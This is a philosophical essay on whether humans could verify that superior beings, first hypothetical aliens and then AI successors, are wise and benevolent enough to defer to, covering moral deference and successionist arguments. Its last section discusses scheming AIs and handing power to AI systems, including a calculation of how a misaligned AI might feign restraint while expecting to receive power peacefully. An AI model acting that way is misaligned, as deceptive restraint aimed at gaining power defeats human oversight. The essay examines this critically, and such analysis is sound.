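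A costly signal can show that the aliens are sincere, but not that they are right about what is good for humans. People have given their lives for opposing causes, so at least some of them died for a bad one, and a being with a mistaken idea of human good might make any sacrifice to bring it about. The veto would also protect humans only while they kept it, and if they agreed to their own removal, they would give up the power that had made the aliens' offer believable.

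### Whether only the good survive

Some writers think that the technology that brought the aliens here by spacecraft is itself evidence of their goodness. According to Big Think, the astronomer Carl Sagan often argued that a species with enormous powers of destruction must have learned to live peacefully, or it would no longer exist.

Ćirković and Katić make the fullest case for this view. They point out that most Earth-like planets are older than the Earth, with a median age about two billion years greater, so any aliens that humans detect will probably come from a much older civilisation. Such a civilisation will have had more time to become wise, and more chances to destroy itself with nuclear weapons or other technology. Civilisations that could not control their aggression will mostly have disappeared. Ćirković and Katić conclude that humans are likely to encounter beings that reason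 well about morality and consistently act on their conclusions.

They also use this to argue for a moral duty to search for such beings. Their argument about moral education needs only a small chance that such aliens exist. They acknowledge that it shows at most that searching is laudable, but they believe a fuller argument could establish a duty. Even if humans should look for morally superior aliens, they would still need to recognise them.

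The argument from survival has some force. Suppose 10 per cent of civilisations that invent such weapons are morally wise, and that a wise civilisation has a 90 per cent chance of surviving each dangerous century, while the others have a 50 per cent chance. After ten such centuries, about 98 per cent of the survivors would be wise. As Ćirković and Katić say, luck matters little over many civilisations, and in this example few foolish ones would be lucky enough to survive all ten centuries.

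The result changes if there is another way to survive. Suppose 10 of the 90 unwise civilisations are tyrannies that keep the peace by crushing all dissent, and survive as often as the wise ones. After ten centuries, only about half of the survivors would be wise, and another million dangerous centuries would not raise the share above half. We cannot tell from survival alone how a civilisation avoided destroying itself.

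This matters for Williams's visitors, who have learned from long experience that too much independence leads to disorder and destruction. If civilisations that put order first are more likely to survive, old civilisations will tend to put order first whether or not they are right to. Humans could not use the aliens' survival to settle whether peace is worth the loss of a culture. A species might also be peaceful at home and ruthless towards strangers. Scientific American's *Astroethics and Cosmocentrism* notes that humans show a mixture of altruism and evil, and asks whether there is any reason to believe altruism has triumphed elsewhere. Ćirković and Katić leave open whether their superior beings would know more than humans about what is right.

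Sagan's argument relies on the dangers of technology, while Danaher relies on intelligence alone, suspecting that an intelligent being would discover moral truths and act on them. Bostrom's opposing view, which he calls the orthogonality thesis, is that more or less any level of intelligence could go with more or less any final goal. He defines intelligence as skill at prediction, planning and finding means to an end. A being could have all of these skills and want only to count the grains of sand on Boracay, and greater intelligence would make it better at counting without giving it a reason to stop.

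Bostrom draws some support from Hume, who held that beliefs cannot move anyone to act without a desire. On that view, a being could know exactly what was right and not care. But Bostrom's thesis does not depend on Hume. Even if moral knowledge always motivates those who have it, a being might have a stronger desire for something else, or it might be brilliant at planning and never acquire that knowledge. Bostrom borrows Parfit's example of a man who plans his life sensibly but does not care about pain he will feel on future Tuesdays. The man may be irrational, but he could still be highly intelligent.

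Danaher points out in *Bostrom on superintelligence 1* (2014) that some of these replies assume a being could have final goals so strong and stable that they override everything else. Bostrom also allows exceptions. A being with very little memory could not have very complicated goals, and one that badly wanted to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long. Armstrong defends a narrower version of the thesis in *General Purpose Intelligence*, that superintelligent agents with essentially arbitrary goals could exist in our universe.

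The orthogonality thesis is only about what is possible, so it refutes the claim that intelligent aliens must be good without showing that they probably aren't. Bostrom himself expects evolved aliens to have more familiar motives than an artificial mind might have. They would probably care about food, injury and their offspring, and a social species might also care about loyalty and reputation. The argument from survival is compatible with the thesis because it relies on the history that such aliens would share. It can raise humans' initial estimate of the odds that the aliens are good.

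### What each argument could answer

The phrase "wiser and benevolent" raised four questions. Interactive proofs could answer the one about intelligence almost beyond doubt and confirm the mathematics behind the aliens' verdict, but they could not answer the questions about moral judgment or care.

Chappell's method bears on whether the aliens judge right and wrong well and whether they care about others, including humans. It could give humans good reason to think the aliens were decent, but it could not easily show that they were wiser. A record of moral advances that humans came to understand would be better evidence of superior judgment. The aliens' survival might slightly raise the odds that they judge well, but it is weaker evidence of how they treat strangers.

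The aliens could partly show that they cared about humans through sacrifice or restraint. If they gave up real power over humans, or had left it unused for a century, humans could reasonably conclude that they were not conquerors in disguise. Humans would still not know whether the aliens were right about what was good for humans.

To know that the aliens' verdict was correct, humans would need an explanation they could follow. If the aliens proposed reforming human culture, humans might consider the reasons for one reform at a time and stop when they were no longer convinced. They could not stop partway through the removal of humanity, so they would need to understand the whole case before agreeing to it.

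## Whether humans should defer to a superior moral judge

The aliens' case for removing humanity might be too long or too strange for any human to understand. People could still accept the conclusion because the aliens had reached it. This would be moral deference, which means adopting a moral judgment because someone else holds it, without understanding the reasons. Philosophers disagree about whether people should defer even to an adviser they know is reliable.

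*Deference and Ideals of Practical Agency*, by Jonathan Knutzen, describes Williams's example of a student who cannot see the force of a professor's moral reasoning but accepts the conclusion on the professor's authority. According to Alison Hills's *Moral Testimony* (2013), Williams found the idea of such deference ridiculous.

### Deferring about facts and deferring about values

Hardly anyone objects to deferring to others about facts. Hills imagines someone who wonders whether it is wrong to eat meat. That person can ask a friend whether animals suffer and believe the answer, but it seems odd to settle whether eating meat is wrong in the same way. Fileva (2022), in *Moral Testimony and Collective Moral Governance*, calls deference impure when one person accepts another's moral judgment only because the other knows far more of the non-moral facts. Pure deference means relying on someone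 else's moral reasoning.

In *Google Morals, Virtue, and the Asymmetry of Deference* (2012), the American philosopher Robert Howell draws a further distinction between derivative and foundational deference. In his example, someone whose parents want to know whether they were good parents asks a priest whether to lie to them. She already believes that lying is wrong and that she must honour her parents. Her deference is derivative because the priest only works out which of her own values should prevail. It would be foundational if she went to him to learn what is right and came away with a value that did not follow from any she already had. Howell finds derivative deference somewhat troubling and foundational deference much more so.

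Accepting the case for removing humanity could involve three kinds of deference to the aliens making it. People might have to accept the aliens' prediction that nothing will improve until humans are gone. They might also have to accept the aliens' judgment, based on how they weigh human values, that the improvement would be worth the loss. If the aliens were aiming at a good that no human had ever valued, people would have to take a new value on trust. A record of accurate predictions could justify accepting the prediction, but it wouldn't support the judgment or the new value.

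We also seem to expect more of people in moral matters than in factual ones. Fileva points out that nobody minds if you let a companion calculate the tip, even out of laziness, but we expect people to at least try to reason through a moral question themselves. Knutzen adds that it matters how long the deference lasts. Someone who learns from a friend how far arctic foxes roam can still cite the friend 20 years later. But it would be disappointing if the friend's word were still their only reason by then for believing that hunting the foxes to extinction would be wrong.

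### The duty to avoid doing wrong

The best-known argument for moral deference starts from the risk of making a mistake. The philosopher David Enoch defended it in *A Defense Of Moral Deference* (2014), and his abstract, *Moral Deference*, sets out the main steps. Other things being equal, people have a duty to minimise their risk of doing wrong. Relying on someone who is more likely to judge a question correctly reduces that risk. Deferring to a moral expert is therefore sometimes a duty, and can even be admirable.

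Knutzen retells an example from Enoch's life. When fighting breaks out in the Middle East, Enoch tends to get swept up in nationalistic feeling, which he regrets once he has calmed down. His colleague Alon takes a sober view from the start, and Enoch usually comes to agree with him within weeks. Enoch thinks that when the next conflict begins and he has to vote, he should adopt Alon's opinion at once.

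The argument is convincing here because Enoch has the kind of track record McGrath described, of past disagreements in which he came round to the other view. He also knows what distorts his judgment before he comes round. A similar record would be weaker evidence if the adviser had superhuman powers of persuasion.

Enoch admits that deference still seems "fishy". His explanation is that we expect people to respond emotionally to what makes an act wrong, not just to the fact that it is wrong. Someone who knows only on Alon's word that a war is unjust may not be moved by what makes it unjust. Fileva doubts this explanation, because people who feel nothing about a disaster in a distant country can still judge it terrible, and nobody thinks they reached that judgment improperly.

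Gopal Sreenivasan, a philosopher at Duke University, thinks even defenders of moral deference apologise for it too much. In *A Plea for Moral Deference*, Sreenivasan (2015) imagines that his poor cousin from the country is coming to town for a job interview and needs somewhere to stay. He could put the cousin on the floor of his cramped flat, find a friend with a spare couch, or pay for a modest hotel. He has no idea whether generosity requires him to pay for the hotel, so he asks Gina, whom he knows to be a model of generosity. She tells him the friend's couch is perfectly good, and he believes her without seeing why she is right.

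Critics say that a person who defers gives up the chance to understand the answer. Sreenivasan replies that if he cannot understand it anyway, he has no such chance to give up. He will not understand it whether he defers, guesses or does nothing, so the value of understanding does not count against deferring at all. If he could have worked out the answer, he may be at fault for not trying, but the fault is not in deferring, because he would be equally at fault if he had guessed.

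This reply fits the aliens' verdict well, since people lose no understanding by deferring about something no human could understand. However, Sreenivasan requires that the adviser be a more reliable judge than the person who defers, and that this person know it. In the example, he stipulates that both conditions hold.

Sreenivasan does suggest how people might identify a reliable judge of a single virtue. Anyone who knows what kindness is can see that it is kind to help an old lady across the street, so people can notice who does such things most reliably. He thinks they can reasonably trust that person about less obvious kindnesses, because the same abilities are involved. He does not claim that this works for deciding what is right all things considered, which also means settling conflicts between kindness and everything else that matters, and he leaves open whether there is any good way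 to identify experts on that. Whether to remove humanity is a question about what is right all things considered, so even a being that was plainly a model of kindness would not have shown that it could answer that question.

Bostrom made a broader case for deference in *Superintelligence*. He argued that a superintelligence's beliefs would probably be more accurate than ours on most topics, so we should defer to its opinion whenever feasible. EA Forum's *Principle of epistemic deference* describes this as a rule of thumb. Bostrom was considering how to decide which values to give such a system. He suggested letting the superintelligence do some of the work of finding out what is good, since people may be wrong about it.

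The principle concerns what a superintelligence believes, but humans would have only what it told them. Bostrom holds that intelligence does not guarantee good goals, so a superintelligence could have more accurate beliefs than humans and still give worse advice.

### Knowing that something is wrong without knowing why

Hills accepts that people can acquire moral knowledge on someone else's word. What they usually cannot acquire that way is moral understanding, which she describes as a set of six abilities. Suppose it is wrong to hide a fatal diagnosis from a patient because this would deny her the chance to plan her last months. Someone who understands why it is wrong can:

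- follow this explanation when another person gives it
- explain it in their own words
- work out that hiding the diagnosis is wrong from the fact that it would deny her that chance
- give this reason when told only that hiding the diagnosis is wrong
- reach the right conclusion in a similar case, such as hiding a firm's coming collapse from its workers
- give the right reason in the similar case

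People develop these abilities mainly through practice, the way they learn to swim or ride a bicycle. Hills thinks they matter partly because they help people judge new cases and partly because they allow people to act for the right reasons. She recalls Kant's two shopkeepers, who both give the correct change, one out of duty and the other out of self-interest. A third shopkeeper might give the correct change only because somebody told him it was right. He may mean well, but Hills denies that his action has moral worth, because he is not responding to the reasons that make it right. *Becoming One's Own Moral Compass* quotes her description of a virtuous person as "her own moral compass".

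As Knutzen notes, Hills claimed in *Moral Testimony and Moral Epistemology* (2009) that ordinary adults have strong reasons not to rely on other people's moral judgments, even those of experts. But she also conceded there that people probably have most reason to defer in some situations. Hills later compared these situations to drinking. A temperate person would drink one glass of wine, but someone who can never stop at one should not try to do the same. Similarly, some people should practise making moral judgments, while others would do better to find someone who can tell them what to do.

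Sreenivasan thinks this concession gives up the main point. Chappell replies more mildly in *Testimony and Moral Understanding* (2013). He agrees that relying on someone's word is often less than ideal, but says this does not make it bad, and that ignoring reliable advice may not improve anyone's understanding. The philosopher Julia Markovits offers a counterexample about moral worth. A patient who takes a medicine because the doctor says it is the right one surely does the right thing for the right reason.

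Others doubt that a lack of understanding is what bothers us about deference. Fileva notes that people often trust their own moral intuitions without being able to explain them. For example, killing one person to save five seems right in some versions of the trolley problem and wrong in others. Philosophers have struggled to say why, yet few of them criticise people for having an opinion. Paulina Sliwa, in *Moral Understanding as Knowing Right from Wrong*, argues that moral understanding is simply the ability to know right from wrong. She thinks the list of six abilities is too narrow and cannot explain why first-hand experience is important for moral understanding.

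### Google Morals

Howell imagines a phone app called Google Morals, which answers moral questions as easily as a map app gives directions. He supposes that its users know it is reliable, so their unease about using it cannot come from the difficulty of finding an expert. Something still seems wrong with one user, Gary, who wants to do the right thing but doesn't trust himself to know what it is, so he looks up every moral question and does what the app says.

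Howell finds fault with Gary's character, though he does not think that Gary's actions are wrong or even that he should stop using the app. Gary is well-meaning and good at looking things up, but his honest and kind acts do not come from honesty or kindness. A psychopath could learn from the same app that suffering is bad and remain unmoved by it. Beliefs adopted through deference also tend to be disconnected from a person's other beliefs. For example, Gary may read that it is wrong to hurt animals that cannot reason, without seeing that this bears on animals that have no concept of themselves.

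Howell uses two more characters to show why he thinks understanding is only part of what is missing. Urkel is an expert on moral theory but has no moral intuitions, so he looks up the basic judgments and can then explain everything that follows from them. Ursula cannot explain much, but she reliably does the right thing and has the right feelings about it. Howell thinks Ursula has something admirable that Urkel may lack, but that she would be better still if she understood her reasons.

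Hills doubts that deference has to damage people's character. A belief they accept on someone's word may fit well with their other beliefs and move them to act, and an intuition can also be isolated from their other beliefs and fail to move them. Trusting a reliable adviser might even be a first step towards the unified character that Howell values.

The objections from understanding and virtue count more against the aliens' plan to reform humans than against their plan to remove them. A society that followed the aliens' instructions in everything might be peaceful and just, but its members would be like Gary. If the aliens removed humanity, no humans would be left with characters to improve. A defender of deference can also reply that when other people's lives are at stake, someone who refuses good advice in order to remain a better moral agent puts their own character ahead of the victims.

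### Losing the ability to notice a bad adviser

Habitual deference could also make people worse at choosing whom to trust. Knutzen compares moral beliefs to a map that people use to navigate new cases. When people defer, they fill in parts of the map with answers but not the explanations that would help them with similar cases. He mentions research showing that people who look for explanations are more likely to discover general rules and patterns, so people who never look for explanations may end up with a poor map.

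In *Epistemic Deference to AI* (2025), the philosopher Benjamin Lange describes a similar danger for doctors, lawyers and engineers. A specialist who always accepts an AI system's answer may eventually lose the skill needed to check or challenge it. Lange is writing about expert knowledge in general, but people could lose moral skill in the same way. They would then be unable to notice when an adviser's verdicts became inconsistent.

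Deference has a further weakness when a whole society practices it. Knutzen argues that people who think independently bring different ideas to a problem and can correct one another's mistakes. If most of them copy their opinions from the same source, its errors will spread throughout the society. Humans who had relied on the aliens for generations might all agree that the aliens were wise, but this would be no better evidence than the agreement of Goldman's disciples with their guru.

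None of this is a strong reason against deferring once, because the danger comes from never reconsidering the opinion one has accepted. Children learn morality largely by accepting what adults tell them, and many later correct the adults. Enoch likewise relies on Alon's opinion only until he has had time to form his own.

### A presumption that can be overridden

Knutzen therefore takes a middle position. He thinks there is a standing presumption against moral deference, but other reasons can outweigh it. Fileva defends a similar presumption, on which moral deference is "guilty until proven innocent".

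Knutzen supports the presumption with four values. The first two, already mentioned, are preserving people's skill at moral reasoning and correcting society's moral mistakes. The third is being able to justify oneself to others. If Tammy is a vegetarian only because Sam told her eating meat is wrong, she can give people reasons to trust Sam, but not her own reasons for thinking it is wrong. The fourth is taking part in morality as an insider who sees the point of its rules. Knutzen imagines a society that ostracizes people for a long time if they don't hop on one foot at bus stops, though none of them knows why they must. People who follow moral rules only on someone's say-so are in a similar position, even if the rules are good.

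These reasons are strong enough to make thinking for oneself the default, but Knutzen does not think they always outweigh the reasons to defer. If someone must decide whether to end life support for a patient in a coma, and reasonably believes that another person is better placed to decide, it would be reckless not to defer. The case for deferring is clearest when people have to act, the stakes are high and they have good reason to think that the other person judges better. Otherwise they may accept some risk of error. He compares this to raising children, since parents don't have to hand their children over to whoever would do a slightly better job, even though their own mistakes do some harm.

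This position also accounts for what is reasonable in the opposing arguments. Enoch can follow Alon when a vote is due, and the position explains why he should keep thinking about the war afterwards. It also avoids a difficulty for Hills's view. If the reason not to defer were the chance of gaining understanding, people would have less reason to think for themselves about the questions they were least likely to understand. Knutzen doubts that less educated people should defer more for this reason alone.

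The position is less secure, however, when applied to superior beings. Knutzen argues that moral experts are not as far ahead of ordinary people as experts in physics are, so everyone can contribute to moral inquiry. A superior being might be that far ahead, which would remove part of the case for the presumption. High stakes also favour deference only if the adviser is trustworthy, and are otherwise a reason for caution.

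Urgency can also be abused, since an impostor would have a good reason to announce a deadline. Williams's aliens have studied human history at leisure, and nothing in his story requires a quick answer. Finally, deferring once is fairly harmless on this view because people can think the question through later, which would be impossible if humanity had been removed.

### How sure people would have to be

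A simple calculation shows how much the case for deference depends on knowing who the adviser is. Suppose a person gives the right answer to 70 per cent of hard moral questions, and a genuine superior judge gives the right answer to 90 per cent. If she knows that the judge is genuine, she will make fewer mistakes by deferring. But suppose that an impostor would give the right answer only 20 per cent of the time, because a wrong answer usually suits its aims. If *p* is her confidence that the judge is genuine before she hears its answer, the probability that deferring will lead her to the right answer is:

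0.9*p* + 0.2(1 − *p*) = 0.2 + 0.7*p*

This is greater than her own 0.7 only if *p* is greater than 0.5 / 0.7, or about 71 per cent. The threshold changes if the other numbers do:

| She is right | Genuine judge is right | Impostor is right | Confidence she needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 90% | 20% | 71% |
| 70% | 90% | 50% | 50% |
| 70% | 90% | 0% | 78% |
| 85% | 90% | 20% | 93% |
| 50% | 90% | 20% | 43% |

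Enoch's duty to minimise the risk of wrongdoing therefore requires her to defer above the threshold and to rely on her own judgment below it, even if she thinks the judge is probably genuine. Sreenivasan can defer to Gina without reservation because he has stipulated that *p* is 100 per cent. Their arguments show what people should do once they have solved the credentials problem, but not how to solve it.

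Good conduct might raise her confidence above the threshold. In the earlier example with some flawless impostors, 60 good acts left humans 81 per cent confident that a being was benevolent. If every benevolent being were a genuine superior judge, deferring would give the right answer about 77 per cent of the time. But later in that example, one in four benevolent beings has a mistaken idea of human good. If the mistaken beings were right half the time, deferring would succeed only about 69 per cent of the time, and she would do slightly better on her own.

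The threshold also depends on the question. Most people are presumably right more than 70 per cent of the time about whether it is wrong to kill everyone in a peaceful town. If a person were 95 per cent reliable on such questions, she should not defer to a judge that was right 90 per cent of the time, even if she were certain it was genuine. Defenders of the aliens might answer that humans are biased about survival in particular. They would then have to show that this bias makes humans much less reliable than the aliens.

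Habitual deference would make people worse judges, which would lower the threshold for deferring. If a person's reliability fell from 70 to 50 per cent after years of relying on her adviser's answers, the confidence she needed in the adviser would fall from 71 to 43 per cent. She would have more reason to keep deferring but be less able to tell whether she should. An impostor could therefore gain by encouraging people to ask it about everything.

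These figures are based on the assumptions that every mistake is equally bad and that an impostor's lies are spread evenly over all questions. An impostor would do better to answer small questions honestly and lie about the few that mattered to it. It might be right 99 times in 100 but wrong about whether humanity should continue to exist. That mistake would also be irreversible, which is a reason to demand a level of confidence above the threshold.

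### Replacing one's own reasons or weighing them

Even people who have good reason to trust a superior judge must decide how much weight to give its verdict. The American philosopher Linda Zagzebski, following Joseph Raz, argued that an authority's judgment should replace a person's own reasons rather than be added to them. Lange calls this view "AI preemptionism" when it is applied to AI systems. The main argument for it is the authority's track record. For example, a judge might be right 90 per cent of the time and a person 70 per cent of the time. If she follows her own judgment instead of the judge's in a randomly chosen half of cases, she will be right only 80 per cent of the time.

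Lange objects that even an excellent authority may overlook something a layperson knows. He also argues that people who have learned to trust a corrupt authority will find it hard to stop if they set aside every reason to doubt it. And if a system gives only an answer, people who set aside their own reasons don't have the system's reasons to replace them. He recommends a total-evidence view, on which the authority's verdict is one reason among others, though often a weighty one.

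Bayes' rule shows how the two views differ. Suppose the person and the judge disagree about a yes-or-no question, both answers seemed equally likely beforehand, and their errors are independent. Her own opinion has a likelihood ratio of 0.7 / 0.3, or about 2.3, in favour of her answer. The genuine judge's opinion has a ratio of 0.9 / 0.1 = 9 in favour of the other answer. Together they favour the judge's answer by about 3.9 to 1, so it is about 79 per cent likely to be right. If she had replaced her own reasons with the judge's verdict, she would have been 90 per cent confident in it.

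Now suppose she was only 80 per cent sure the judge was genuine. Its answers would then be right 76 per cent of the time on average, but when it disagreed with her, its answer would be only about 58 per cent likely to be right. She should still follow it if she has to choose and both mistakes would be equally bad. But 58 per cent is not much higher than the chance of winning Cowen's wager with the Earth.

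The assumption of independence matters because, if the judge has already considered all her reasons and seen where they go wrong, adding them back in would count them twice. But she may not be able to find out whether the judge has done this, and if she has noticed something it overlooked, ignoring that would waste evidence.

Lange gives four circumstances in which people should withhold deference or reconsider it:

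- The question lies outside the field in which the system has proved itself.
- There is evidence of systematic bias or recurring errors.
- A human or AI authority of similar reliability disagrees.
- People have independent reasons that the system plausibly did not consider.

Otherwise, he says, they should defer. He also thinks that few current AI systems meet the standards for an authority, and mentions narrowly focused medical imaging systems as among the closest.

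Another proposal, epistemic heed, requires more effort from the person receiving the advice. People should use their own reason as much as possible while paying careful attention to what a superintelligence says. They should try to understand its opinion, reasoning and evidence, and compare these with their own judgment. When they disagree with it, they should take its superiority seriously and treat the disagreement as a chance to find out where they went wrong. This would help them keep their judgment in practice. However, the proposal assumes a perfect superintelligence that is both powerful and well-disposed, so it too applies only after people have found out whom to trust.

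Both approaches allow people to act on a verdict whose reasoning nobody can follow. On Lange's view, a doctor could act on an AI system's reading of a scan without knowing how it reached its answer, provided the system had a good record on such scans and none of the four warnings applied. Heed would be harder to practise, because people could not study the adviser's reasoning and could only compare its verdict with their own. But on this approach, they should still lean towards the advice when the adviser is evidently superior.

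The aliens' verdict on humanity would probably fail Lange's conditions even if they had given excellent advice about everything else, because the question lies outside any field in which they had proved themselves. Humans might also know something about the value of human life from living it that the aliens had missed. A doctor who trusts an unexplained scan can rely on earlier patients whose later health showed that the system was right. If the aliens had removed other species before, there would be no survivors to provide similar evidence about whether the aliens had been right.

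## Claims that AI successors would be good

Some people hope that AI developers will build beings much like Williams's imaginary aliens. Successionism is the view that it would be acceptable or good for AI to take humanity's place. Successionists believe that AIs could become humans' moral superiors, according to the Vox article *The people who want AI to replace humanity*. It describes a symposium in New York where Brad Carson, a former member of Congress, said that AI could be just a tool for people. The organiser told him he was probably in the only room in the country where most people disagreed with him.

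If AI took humanity's place, humans might live on while AI made the important decisions, or they might die out. Successionists welcome the change for different reasons, and what people would have to verify depends on the reason.

### Intelligent, happy or worthy

Richard Sutton, a computer scientist at the University of Alberta, expects succession whether or not anyone wants it. He gave a four-part argument in a 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. First, no government or organisation speaks for all of humanity, so nobody can settle how the world should be run. Second, researchers will eventually work out how intelligence works. Third, they will not stop at the human level. Fourth, the most intelligent beings will gain resources and power over time, and these will be AIs or AI-augmented humans.

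This is a forecast, and it could come true however bad the successors were. Sutton accepts that some possible outcomes are bad, but he welcomes succession because the universe would be moving from beings that reproduce without understanding how they work to beings that intelligent minds design. In the abstract for his talk *The future of AI*, he writes that if AI is the inevitable next big step in the development of the universe, people should embrace it with courage and pride. People could confirm fairly easily that a successor was part of this transition, just by establishing that it was intelligent and could design others, but that would not tell them how it would treat anyone. Williams would add that the universe has no point of view from which the transition could matter.

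Patel agreed with the forecast but did not share Sutton's optimism about it. He said people could think of AIs as their descendants and still worry about handing them power, just as they would worry about handing power to a future generation of Nazis, even though those Nazis would be human. Sutton replied that humanity's record is pretty bad, so he is open to change. Patel answered that a Russian who disliked the tsar in the 1900s still had reason to ask what kind of change was being proposed. Sutton also said that any change should be voluntary. People would then have to verify that they had agreed freely, which would be difficult if the AI could talk them into almost anything.

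The philosopher Derek Shiller defended replacement on different grounds in *In Defense of Artificial Replacement* (2017). He argued that if people could create artificial creatures with much better lives than human ones, they should bring about human extinction so that the Earth's resources could go to those creatures. As with Savulescu's "vastly superior lives", the creatures' lives must go well for them, but the creatures need not be wise or kind.

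Anyone who accepts this argument needs to know that the creatures would be conscious, because a system that feels nothing has no good life to weigh against human lives. Humans could reasonably assume that the aliens had minds and ask only what they wanted, but with AI the "thick" doubt about whether there is any experience at all becomes a practical problem. An AI lacks the human-like body that Mill's inference relied on. Its behaviour is also weaker evidence of a mind, because a system that has learned from many human sentences about joy might produce more of them without feeling joy. *AI for AI for epistemics* warns that people or AI systems relying on bad reasoning might give the universe to digital minds that are not conscious, or might mistreat ones that are.

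Daniel Faggella, who organised the New York symposium, argues for what he calls a worthy successor, a mind so capable and wise that people would gladly prefer it to decide the future of life. In *Michael Levin*, an episode of his podcast, he describes the series as exploring which posthuman intelligences "deserve to steer the future beyond humanity". But people might also gladly prefer an impostor, so their preference could not show that the mind deserved its position. They would have to say which quality made it worthy and then look for it. *Susan Schneider*, a later episode with a philosopher of mind, is subtitled "Intelligence Is Everywhere, Consciousness Maybe Not". Accounts of worthiness differ on whether a successor that was intelligent but not conscious would be worthy or have no worth at all.

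### Six conditions for handing over decisions

In *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs*, Bentham's Bulldog (June 2026) makes an argument that depends directly on wisdom and benevolence. Bentham's Bulldog is the pen name of Matthew Adelstein, a utilitarian blogger who wrote the essay while visiting Forethought, the research organisation that published it. He supports Faggella's idea of a worthy successor, but he does not want humans removed. They could keep the solar system, for example, while AIs decided what to do with the rest of the universe. He wants people to trust AIs and to let them make decisions, though *Types of Handoff to AIs* points out that people can do one without the other.

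He expects AIs to become more virtuous and more intelligent than people, and quick enough to manage a period of very rapid change. He also thinks that nearly all the value of the future depends on moral questions that philosophers have not settled, such as whether it is good to create additional people. Totalism ranks outcomes by their total welfare, whereas critical-level theories count an additional life as an improvement only if its welfare is above a certain level. If total welfare is greatest in a world with vast numbers of barely good lives, a critical-level theorist would think that world actively bad. A totalist might think the critical-level theorist's best world has about 1 per cent of the value that was possible.

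Bentham's Bulldog guesses that a world guided by a compromise among reasonable moral theories would have less than a tenth of the value of the best world. He guesses that a world with no such guidance, which is what he expects if humans stay in charge, would have less than a tenth of that. He lists six conditions that AIs should meet before people hand over most critical decisions:

- There is strong evidence that they are aligned and are not scheming.
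- They are good at philosophy, want to find the moral truth, and sometimes hold moral views that people do not.
- They are willing to keep changing their values in response to evidence, instead of locking in the ones they have.
- They have coherent preferences that change only for good reasons.
- They are intelligent enough for the decisions they will make.
- They have made good low-stakes decisions, such as running a company, and have then spent a period advising people on high-stakes ones.

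People could check an AI's intelligence, coherence and business results by ordinary means. But a totalist AI and a critical-level AI might, without either deceiving anyone, run a company in exactly the same way and give the same advice about wars and epidemics. Their differences might appear only when one of them had to decide how to populate a galaxy. If Bentham's Bulldog is right about the stakes, the trial period would probably not reveal the differences that matter most.

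His third condition makes the problem harder. An AI that keeps revising its values will eventually act on values nobody has tested, so people would have to verify how it reasons as well as whether it is kind now. A reader replying on Forethought's website asked why an aligned AI would ever endorse a morality different from ours, and whether one that did would be misaligned by definition. It would not be misaligned if its makers had intended it to do whatever is right. But if such an AI announced a shocking conclusion, its makers could not tell from their shock alone whether it had discovered a moral truth or gone wrong.

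Bentham's Bulldog agrees that nobody should hand power to AIs until they are confident that alignment is solved, unless the alternative is worse. He guesses that people will be able to verify this fairly soon after advanced AI exists, partly because methods for understanding AI systems are improving. His other reason is that a misaligned superintelligence could probably kill or disempower humanity, so in the long run people will either be dead or know that it is aligned.

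Restraint is better evidence from a being that could seize power than from one that still needs human trust. The evidence would be weaker if people had already announced that they would hand over power to a being that behaved well. Suppose an aligned AI would certainly leave humans alone for the next 50 years, and a misaligned one would do so 20 per cent of the time, perhaps because attacking is risky. Fifty years of being left alone would have a likelihood ratio of 1 / 0.2 = 5 in favour of alignment. If the misaligned AI expected to receive power peacefully, it might wait 90 per cent of the time, and the ratio would fall to about 1.1. Another reader mainly objected that it is difficult to solve alignment and to verify that it has been solved "robustly, forever".

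### Asking the AI for the moral truth

Suppose an AI reflects for a long time and comes to value something strange. Bentham's Bulldog asks how people would know whether it was objectively valuable or just something the AI had come to like. His answer is "we ask the AI", once there is some assurance that it is good at philosophy. He reasons that an AI that can discover moral truths can also discover whether there are any. If there are none, in his view, it should pursue a compromise among the views that people would hold after ideal reflection. For example, if half of them would become totalists and a fifth critical-level theorists, totalism would get half the votes in an imaginary parliament and critical-level theory would get a fifth.

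This would be circular if people had only the AI's word that it was good at philosophy. But Bentham's Bulldog wants people to test the AI before they ask, just as someone who has tested a scale with known weights can reasonably trust it with an unknown one. He says the worry comes down to whether they can verify that the AI is doing good philosophy. They would also need outside evidence that it was reporting its findings honestly, since a brilliant philosopher can lie.

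The essay suggests surveying professional philosophers about whether AIs are better at philosophy than the best humans, and designing benchmarks (standard sets of test questions). In a follow-up, *Can AI do philosophy?*, Bentham's Bulldog says philosophers should assess how well an AI reasons, not whether they agree with its conclusions. Philosophers can spot a bad argument, but they would give both Korsgaard and Singer excellent marks for their reasoning, and at most one of them has the right moral theory. Bentham's Bulldog acknowledges that an ideal Kantian might be neither better nor worse at philosophy than an ideal utilitarian. To grade conclusions instead, both the philosophers and the benchmark designers would already need to know the correct answers.

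He also proposes an "escalating ladder" for producing AIs much better at philosophy than any human. Human philosophers would help select AIs slightly better than themselves, those AIs would assess the next generation, and so on. The plan assumes that people can recognise better philosophy than they can produce, as many readers of the philosopher Derek Parfit can. A reader on Forethought's website said this assumption was not at all obvious. Fin Moorhouse, who interviewed Adelstein for Forethought's podcast, doubted that AIs assessing one another would work as well as the plan needs.

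Small errors could also add up. If each generation had a 95 per cent chance of choosing a successor that was really better, and nothing later corrected a bad choice, the chance that the first ten choices were all good would be 0.95¹⁰, or about 60 per cent, and after 20 generations it would be about 36 per cent. Later generations might notice an earlier mistake, but they might also have inherited it from the examiners who chose them. *AI for AI for epistemics* makes a similar point, that bootstrapping could produce a system that was very good at the wrong thing without anyone knowing how to detect it.

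Bentham's Bulldog thinks a plan from the researcher Carl Shulman is arguably more promising. Developers would train several superintelligences to reason in different ways. One might rely heavily on intuitions, for example, while another might prefer simple theories even when they fit the data less well. People would test them on questions with checkable answers, in subjects such as mathematics, physics and forecasting, and then ask the best performers about ethics.

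This test uses known weights and none of the AI's moral opinions, but it assumes that methods that succeed in checkable subjects also succeed in ethics. Physicists learned to distrust their intuitions about motion because experiments contradicted them. A system that extended this distrust to ethics might dismiss the intuition that torture is wrong, and no experiment would correct it. Two systems might also do equally well on every checkable question and differ only in how much weight they gave to moral intuitions, in which case their scores would be no evidence about which to believe.

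When a reader raised the first of these worries, Bentham's Bulldog suggested also testing the AIs on philosophical questions where people are confident of the answer. The reader replied that people should also ask whether the AIs' basic methods seem plausible in themselves. Both suggestions are sensible, but they make human moral judgment part of the test again, much as Chappell thinks is unavoidable, and they would be most reliable on the questions where people least need a superior being's advice.

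Bentham's Bulldog thinks there is about a 60 per cent chance that an AI able to answer the important moral questions correctly is possible in principle. This is different from the chance that people could tell when they had built one. He also thinks that AIs only somewhat better than the best human philosophers would probably miss most of the future's value, though he would still prefer them to humans.

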